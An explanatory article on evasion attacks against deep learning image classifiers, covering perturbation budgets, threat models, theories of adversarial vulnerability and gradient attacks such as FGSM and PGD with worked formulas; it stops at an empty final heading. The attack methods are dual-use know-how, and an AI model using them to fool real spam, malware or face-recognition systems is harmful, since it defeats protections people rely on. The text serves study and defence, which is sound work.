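# Evasion attacks on deep learning models and why sensitivity to small input changes matters for security

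## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model, without changing the model, so that it gives a wrong output. Examples include misspelling words to get spam past a filter and adding faint, computed noise to a photograph so that an image classifier names the wrong object. Deep learning models, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable numbers, can fail after very slight changes. Course notes from MIT show a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after noise too faint to see is added. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of attacks on training data and on the privacy of models.

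### From pixels to a label

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier turns this list into one score per class (ten scores in Johnson's (2022) teaching example) and outputs the class with the highest score. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes s = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class.

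Lecture slides by Batra work through a toy example with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The "cat" weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0, constant 1.1) give −96.8. The "ship" weights (0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3, constant −1.2) give 60.75, although the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the constant. The model outputs "dog" because that class has the highest score. A deep network stacks many such multiplications, with a non-linear step between layers, but it also turns input numbers into class scores and picks the highest.

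University of Washington's *Lecture 3* describes training as a search for the weights that minimise a loss, a single number that measures how bad the model's scores are for an example whose right answer is known. A common loss converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as this probability approaches zero.

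An attacker changes the image while the model's weights stay fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, a list showing how fast a score or the loss changes as each input value changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient of a class's score is that class's row of weights, so raising the first toy pixel by one raises the dog score by that pixel's weight, 1.5. For a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, and software computes it by applying the chain rule back through the layers. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that the gradient matters for evasion because it gives the direction in which the output changes most.

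### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x. An adversarial example is an input

x' = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x).

Here d is the adversarial perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, and the bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The altered input must also remain a valid image, with every value inside the permitted range. The formula assumes that f(x) was correct and that a change within the budget leaves the true answer the same, so that a person looking at x' would still name the original object. Researchers try to make the second assumption hold by keeping ε small, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

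The two most common norms are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |dᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Experimenters often rescale pixels first. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, for example, divided each pixel value by 255 to get values from 0 to 1 in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy 2017). Because of this rescaling, budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. That is about 3% of the range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values by that much at once.

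The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes differently. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Switching one value from its minimum to its maximum gives a size of 1 under both norms, so this change is smaller under L2 but about thirty times larger under L-infinity. Neither norm measures what people notice, and both may be unsuitable for data other than images. A sensible measure for spam is the number of words altered, and Biggio and colleagues counted added keywords for PDF files.

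The toy classifier shows how a budget limits an attack. Raising the fourth pixel favors "cat", and lowering the other three reduces the dog score more than the cat score. If each pixel may change by up to 109 levels, stopping at 0, the image becomes 0, 122, 0 and 111. The cat score is then 162.1 and the dog score 161.8, so the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". With a budget of 108 levels, the answer is still "dog". A change of 109 levels out of 255 is large, but this image has only four pixels, and classifiers of real images can be fooled with much smaller budgets.

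Researchers define the attacker's problem in two ways. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. *DeepFool* (2015) likewise defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, and uses its size to measure the classifier's robustness at that input. The other approach is to limit the size of the change and look for the most damaging one within that limit. A University of Washington course writes this as maximising the loss on x + d over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

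Biggio and Roli argue that the minimal change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but not of its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the minimum. An input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly. They therefore recommend raising the attacker's budget step by step and plotting accuracy against it. When two models are compared this way, the one with higher accuracy at zero budget may well lose accuracy faster and end up less accurate than the other.

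### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, which is harder. In the toy classifier, an untargeted attack succeeds at a budget of 109, but an attack targeting "ship" can never succeed because every ship weight is lower than the corresponding dog weight, the ship constant is also lower, and pixel values cannot be negative. Biggio and Roli call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific", and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

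Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights, so the attacker can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe scores or labels, or else build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also succeeds against another. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) regard black-box attacks as the most practical and justify the strong white-box assumption as a test against the worst case. Much real work falls between the two, as when an attacker knows the type of model but not its weights.

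Even the term "black-box" can overstate how little the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kinds of pictures it must have been trained on. But someone attacking a malware detector has to find out what it measures, because adding code that never runs does not help evade a detector that monitors only what a program does.

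Evasion also differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model before use. Backdoor attacks are a form of poisoning that is easily confused with evasion. The attacker first plants a trigger during training, such as a small mark on pictures of stop signs labeled "speed limit", and later shows the finished model a stop sign with that mark. This looks just like an evasion attack with a sticker, but it works because of the tampered training, and a cleanly trained model would not have learned to associate the mark with speed limits. Defending against backdoors means guarding the supply of data and models, which does not stop an attacker who has access to the model only after deployment.

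### Three things people call a "small change"

Much confusion about evasion comes from one phrase with several meanings.

An imperceptible digital perturbation is small as measured by a norm. It may change every pixel without a viewer noticing. The formal definition describes this case, and the pig image classified as an airliner is an example. The attacker must be able to edit the model's input directly, or make an object so precisely that a camera captures the intended pixel values.

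An adversarial patch is a visible printed or painted pattern, computed to mislead a model. The patch may cover only a small area, but the pixels inside it can take any value, so a budget of 8/255 per pixel does not apply. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition, and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. People may notice a patch, though it helps the attacker if they take it for decoration or graffiti. The patch must also keep working as distance, angle and light change.

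The third kind of input has an unusual appearance that nobody computed against a model. For example, a fraudster puts on a wig before an automated identity check, or crops and blurs the images on a phishing page. Vassilev and colleagues report that both have been used in practice. Such a change may be large by any norm, and an attacker can guess at it without computing a gradient. It is an evasion attack in the full sense if someone makes it to mislead a model, but people also wear wigs for other reasons. The broader term for such inputs is "out-of-distribution", which means they are unlike the training data, whether or not anyone computed them to cause an error.

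These differences affect what we can conclude from a result. An error on a wig suggests that the training data covered too little, but it is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to tiny changes. Similarly, a proof that changing each pixel by up to 8 levels cannot change the model's answer does not show that the model can withstand a sticker.

### Origins

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. These filters were linear classifiers that gave each word a weight. A spammer could get a message through, and keep it readable, by disguising a few of the words that counted most towards spam or adding a few words typical of legitimate mail.

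For some years researchers hoped that non-linear models would resist evasion. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files that their most aggressive attack evaded in only 0.025% of cases. Biggio and Roli object that this attack was suited to linear models. Biggio and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the detector they were attacking. They only added content, because removing it tends to break a PDF. Against linear detectors, adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough, and an attacker who had only a substitute detector trained on 100 files did almost as well. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but this was in good part due to a weakness of the attack. Their gradient was close to zero over wide regions, so the gradient-based search stalled. It moved again once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known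 legitimate ones.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon later in 2013 while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an input that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, they found almost invisible changes that worked for every sample they tried on every network. They named the results "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled all of a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

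The finding also applies beyond those networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove under mild assumptions that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at nearly the shortest possible L2 distance from the original input.

### Errors by chance and errors by choice

A classifier is usually measured by the share of test examples it gets wrong. Mądry and Kolter note in their tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, that the inputs a model receives in use do not follow the distribution of its training data. An attacker creates this mismatch deliberately by choosing the input, so average accuracy on randomly drawn examples does not measure how well the model performs under attack.

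Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random noise with those of changes computed to cause errors. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits, each with a test error of about 1.6%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images. Computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 made both networks wrong on every image. In another comparison, 51% of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable.

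Their tentative explanation is that adversarial examples are extremely rare among all possible inputs but lie close to almost every ordinary one. A random test set of any size would then practically never contain one, while someone searching near a given image would find one quickly. They admitted they did not know how often such inputs occur.

So a security evaluation has to test whether any change to each input within the budget makes the model err. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it depends on the tester's skill. Without a mathematical proof, it can only be an upper limit on the true value, since a better search may find errors that the first one missed.

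## Theory: why a small change can flip a model's answer

Nearly every trained network has adversarial examples, and researchers still disagree about why. Their explanations involve how a model adds up its inputs, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns in the training data, and how a network stores what it has learned. Each has a convincing demonstration, though often in a setting much simpler than the networks people deploy.

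### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

If the attacker adds a perturbation d to the input of a linear classifier, a score with weights w moves by

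w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may choose each dᵢ freely between −ε and ε. The term wᵢdᵢ is largest when dᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The choice for one value does not restrict the others, so the attacker can do this everywhere at once, and the largest possible shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the average absolute weight is m, the shift across n inputs is εmn. For a fixed budget ε and average weight m, the shift grows in proportion to n.

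Suppose that an image has 3,072 values, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each value then contributes 0.000314 to the shift, and together they contribute about 0.96. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is only 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change is therefore √3,072 ≈ 55 times as effective as random noise of equal size. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could easily find errors by computation when random noise caused none.

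A shift of 0.96 changes the label only if it exceeds the winning class's lead. With several classes, the shift depends on the difference between two rows of weights. In the toy classifier with four pixels, "dog" leads "cat" by 534.7, and the differences between their weights are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0, which add up to 7.1 in absolute value. An attacker would therefore need a budget of about 75 levels according to the formula, but actually needs 109 because two of the pixels reach zero before moving 75 levels. The formula gives the largest shift an attacker could achieve with a given budget, and the limits of the pixel range may reduce it.

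The same sum also applies to adversarial patches. If each value can change across its whole range, changing about 96 of the 3,072 values is enough to produce a shift of 0.96. Those 96 values make up 32 pixels, or about 3% of the picture. This is the best case for the attacker, since most pixels do not start at the end of the range that allows the full change. But it shows why changing a small area without restriction can have as much effect as a faint change everywhere.

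Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a classifier that used a single linear score to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of its range. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits, which are practically black and white. The formula is only an approximation for deep networks, but the researchers expected it to work because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits with the same limit on pixel changes.

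The same study included a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It erred on 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. Unlike an RBF network's response, a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data, so the explanation also applies to out-of-distribution inputs. In another of the study's tests, a deep digit classifier assigned more than 98% of images of pure random noise to some digit with a probability above one half.

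The linear account faces a serious objection. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides input space into a great many regions and is exactly linear within each, but its slopes change at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts these regions along straight lines from an image. The image and its adversarial example lay in different regions, and the network was significantly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper says this falsifies the linear account's basic assumption.

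It does refute the strict version, in which one linear formula holds for both the original and the altered image, but not a weaker version, in which the score can keep moving the same way while the path crosses many borders. If the gradient at the starting point were a poor guide to how the score changes, a method that takes a single step along the gradient's signs would not work as often as it does. The weaker version cannot be used to predict from the weights alone how large a change an attacker needs.

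### Geometry in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether any classifier, linear or not, could avoid having errors close to most inputs. They studied an artificial problem in which the right answer is always known. The model has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres share a centre in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million random ones. Yet a search that moved only along the inner sphere, so that the true answer could not change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

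The authors proved that something like this must happen. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With n = 500 and 1% errors, this comes to about 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21.

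Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. For a given error rate, a model is most robust when its errors form a single cap around one pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the center. In 500 dimensions, it starts at about 0.10. Most points are near the equator and therefore near the cap, so a small change can turn a correct answer into an error. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, and in tests of 60 trained networks of three designs, the distances from points to the nearest error were close to the maximum the proof allows.

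The theorem applies only to models that make some errors. A simpler network, suited to the problem, learned a perfect solution from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires, and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the two spheres, based on the distances between points. Vulnerability is therefore avoidable for this problem, although common training methods produce it.

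Real images do not lie on spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, therefore proved a version for images whose values run from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier gives no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

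1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over all possible images, so it measures how concentrated the class is.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on U. At an L2 budget of 1.74, enough to move each of 3,072 values by 8/255, the formula guarantees something only if U is below about two billion. If the images in a class were so varied that each value ranged over half of its scale, independently of the rest, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, a number with 925 digits. For the formula to guarantee anything, ε would then have to exceed 18, a third of the distance from an all-black to an all-white image. Photographs of one kind of object are surely more concentrated than this, which makes U even larger. The authors concede that their bound is particularly weak for L-infinity budgets.

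Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the result for spheres as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". High dimension leaves little room for error, but it does not show whether a good model of real images could be robust.

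### What the proof for convolutional networks covers

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Daniely and Mehalel consider such a network with random weights, like those used at the start of training, that makes a yes-or-no decision according to the sign of its output. They prove that a single step along the gradient changes the decision with a probability of at least 95%. For an input with d values, most of them not close to zero, the length of the step is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. For 3,072 values, that is about 1.8% of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

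A simplified version of the proof closely resembles the linear argument. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in magnitude, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient for 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The argument only requires the network to be nearly linear over this short distance.

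The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the layers do not widen too much from one to the next, and that the non-linear step is smooth. The last condition rules out ordinary ReLU but not its smooth variants, and the authors conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU too. The earlier *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks of any width, but its proof needs a larger change to the input and gives no method for finding the examples.

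The theorem's most important assumption is that the weights are random. "Most convolutional networks" in the paper's title means most random draws of the weights, but deployed networks are trained. Training pushes the outputs for familiar inputs away from zero, which may break the condition that the output is small, and it also changes the gradient. The theorem therefore shows that the convolutional design provides no protection by itself, so any robustness in a trained network comes from its training.

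### Patterns that people do not see

Ordinary training does not usually do this. One explanation is that fragile patterns help the model classify the training data correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

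A hypothetical example shows why a model would rely on such a feature. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Classifying by the sign of A is correct 84% of the time, and classifying by the sign of B is correct 99.4% of the time, so a model trained for accuracy will rely more on B. But an attacker who can change either feature by 0.1 can reduce the accuracy of B to below 1%, and that of A only to 82%.

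To find out whether real images contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose another class as a target and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary model classify the image as that class. Then they gave the image the target's label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and only the perturbation connected it with cats. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

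With randomly chosen targets, the new model classified 63.3% of the untouched photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. Some of this accuracy may have come from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. A later analysis by Goh found that a model could get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. In a stricter version of the experiment, every image of a class got the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A model that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs "cats" and do worse than chance, but the new model still classified 43.7% of the photographs correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version.

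These numbers are hard to explain unless a perturbation towards "cat" contains something that also occurs in real photographs of cats, and is not just noise that upsets one particular model. In the converse experiment, the training images were rebuilt to keep only the features that a robust model used, and ordinary training on them produced a model with fair robust accuracy. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

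*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) does not claim that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples. It cites Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new model cannot learn to classify. These seem to be faults of a single model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disagrees with the theory but still credits it with explaining why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer. It describes the theory as a view of vulnerability purely in terms of data. That view leaves open how a network represents its non-robust features and why an attack can reach them so easily.

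### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Research on what the internal parts of networks compute suggests an answer. A layer with n units can keep at most n features completely separate, by giving each a direction at right angles to the rest. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than n by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that when one feature becomes active, every feature with an overlapping direction seems to become slightly active too.

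On ordinary inputs, few features are active together, so the interference is small and the network can learn to ignore it. But an attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the feature for "cat" by 0.05. Raising the activation of each by 0.1 raises the "cat" activation by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the image resembles a cat. As in the linear classifier, many small contributions add up, but here they come from stored features instead of pixels.

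*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, perhaps the main one. One is a theoretical argument that interference from superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including why they look like noise and why they transfer between models.

Two more pieces of evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability come from toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the models became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making the models more robust also reduced superposition. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during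 training, lowered the number of features per unit, and models trained without it had about twice as much interference between features.

The last line of evidence concerns ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. The reconstruction was more accurate for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make the activity easier to reconstruct by simplifying it in some other way, such as letting it vary in fewer directions.

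They also found that, in the last group of layers, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones when the attack took many steps, but hardly more when it took a single step. This suggests that activating many overlapping features is not the only way to fool the network. They could not test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, because there is no method for changing the amount of superposition in a real network.

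### Sufficient but not necessary

A cleaner test needs a task whose true answer can be recomputed after every change to the input. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The input consists of pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer, and when that layer has fewer units than there are classes, the network has to use superposition. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing which class has the largest total.

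The best possible perturbation can be calculated from the overlaps between the stored classes. A standard attack found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. In this task, then, superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and removing it removes the vulnerability.

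The second half of that finding does not carry over to image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For CIFAR-10 classes other than the original and the target, they compared the side effects predicted from interference with the actual effects of successful attacks. The correlation was 0.89 with two units for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten units, although attacks still succeeded. The network with two units, where the theory worked best, classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% with ten. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s also suggests that it is not necessary, since it failed on 99% of the altered digits despite having no hidden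 layer in which to store overlapping features.

The effect can also occur without narrow layers. Weight decay is a common setting that keeps weights small during training. Increasing it in vision transformers with no narrow layer reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A developer could therefore increase this kind of weakness unintentionally.

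Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes an explanation for the effect of adversarial training that Gorton and Lewis observed. A robust model gives up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to let them overlap. He used the same toy model, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for non-robust features. At each of the four levels of rarity he tried, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while an ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels.

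The match is perfect partly because of how Elimadi set up the task. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, whereas the attacker's budget was about 1, by a rough calculation from the published settings. An attack of that size can overwhelm any weak feature, so a model trained against it gains little from keeping one. Non-robust features in photographs are not simply faint copies of robust ones, and Elimadi notes that his version is an approximation. The idea is plausible, but he has not yet tested it on a real network.

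### Where the accounts compete and where they fit

Some of these explanations contradict each other. If adversarial examples were only scattered mistakes that high-dimensional geometry puts near every input, a model trained on them should learn nothing about real photographs, but the models of Ilyas and colleagues learned a good deal. Ilyas and colleagues also treat fragility as a property of the feature, fixed by the data and the permitted changes. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust if its direction is separate from those that decide the class and fragile if it overlaps with them. The mislabelled images cannot settle this dispute, because Gorton and Lewis can also explain them by supposing that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

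The accounts otherwise explain different things. The linear argument shows how thousands of tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. The non-robust features account explains why models learn to rely on parts of the input that people ignore, and superposition is another way irrelevant changes can affect a decision. If a model makes any errors at all, geometry limits how far away the nearest one can be.

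The linear argument omits a point shown by the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues. Many small changes can add up in that task too, but without superposition they change the true answer along with the model's. A large shift in the score is an error only if the model adds up its inputs in a way that the true answer does not. Sensitivity alone is therefore not a flaw, since a classifier that never reacted to many small changes would miss some real differences.

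The best evidence about real networks comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who worked with trained classifiers and ordinary photographs. The theorems cover spheres, widely spread data or random weights, and the causal tests of superposition cover toy models. These theorems and tests identify mechanisms that could operate in a deployed system, but they do not show how much of its vulnerability each mechanism causes or predict how often an attack on it will succeed.

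Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to models having similar weights, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to models learning the same fragile patterns in the data. In a toy task studied by Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced separately trained models into the same arrangement of features. Despite their differences, all three accounts suggest that a defender who keeps a model's weights secret but trains it on widely available data gives an attacker much of what they need to build a useful substitute.

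## Digital experiments: how attacks are computed and how well they work

Researchers test a classifier against evasion digitally by changing the pixel values of a set of images and counting how often the model's answer becomes wrong. The usual white-box methods compute these changes from the input gradient. They differ in how many times they compute the gradient and in whether they keep the change within a fixed limit or look for the smallest change that causes an error.

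### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, works within a fixed budget and treats the model as linear near the image. Write L(x, y) for the loss on an image x whose right label is y, and g for the input gradient of that loss. By the linear argument, the most damaging change under an L-infinity budget is then

x' = x + ε·sign(g).

Suppose three colour values are 100, 50 and 200, and their gradients are 0.8, −0.02 and 0.0003. With an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, the values become 108, 42 and 208. The third value moves as far as the first, although it adds almost nothing to the loss, because the budget limits each value's change separately. Under an L2 budget, moving the third value would use up part of the budget shared by all three. The best single step is then d = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which puts nearly all of the change into the first value.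 The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this variant "Fast Gradient L2".

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label t and subtracts its sign, scaled by ε, from the input: x' = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t)). This lowers the loss for t, making t more probable.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The attack changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

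On ImageNet, the one-step method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, so a budget sixteen times as large made little difference. This is probably because the gradient is reliable only near the starting image, and a long step leaves that region. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient per image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends it for tasks that need many adversarial examples, such as adversarial training.

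### Many steps within a budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If xₖ is the image after k steps, gₖ the gradient there and α the length of a step, the next image is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(gₖ)).

The projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted image. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each value to within ε of the original value and to the valid range. For an L2 budget, if the total change d is longer than ε, the projection multiplies d by ε/‖d‖₂.

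Suppose an attack changes a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Such attacks usually start from a random point within the budget, here 117. If the gradient is positive at every step, the first five steps move the value to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would move it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, the upper limit, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value can reverse direction, which is impossible with the one-step method.

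A gradient search could stop at a weak attack when a much stronger one exists within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The searches ended at many different images, often in nearly perpendicular directions, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist, but their restarts found none.

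*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small teaching study, compared the one-step method with PGD on a digit classifier that had 98.63% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks, at 97.67% for the one-step method and 97.58% for PGD. At 0.15, accuracy fell to 60.20% under the one-step method and 32.47% under PGD, so testing with only the one-step method would have made the model look almost twice as accurate as it was under PGD. PGD's result at this budget varied by less than 0.2 percentage points across five random starts, which fits the finding that most searches end at similar losses.

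At a budget of 0.30, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.41% and the one-step method reduced it to 1.72%. Even 0.41% may be too high, because the 20 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by only 0.20 in total, so a pixel that started at one edge of the permitted range could not reach the other. Such details matter when judging a claim that a model survived an attack, and so does the budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. High reported accuracy at such a budget can only mean that the attack was weak.

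### The smallest change that works

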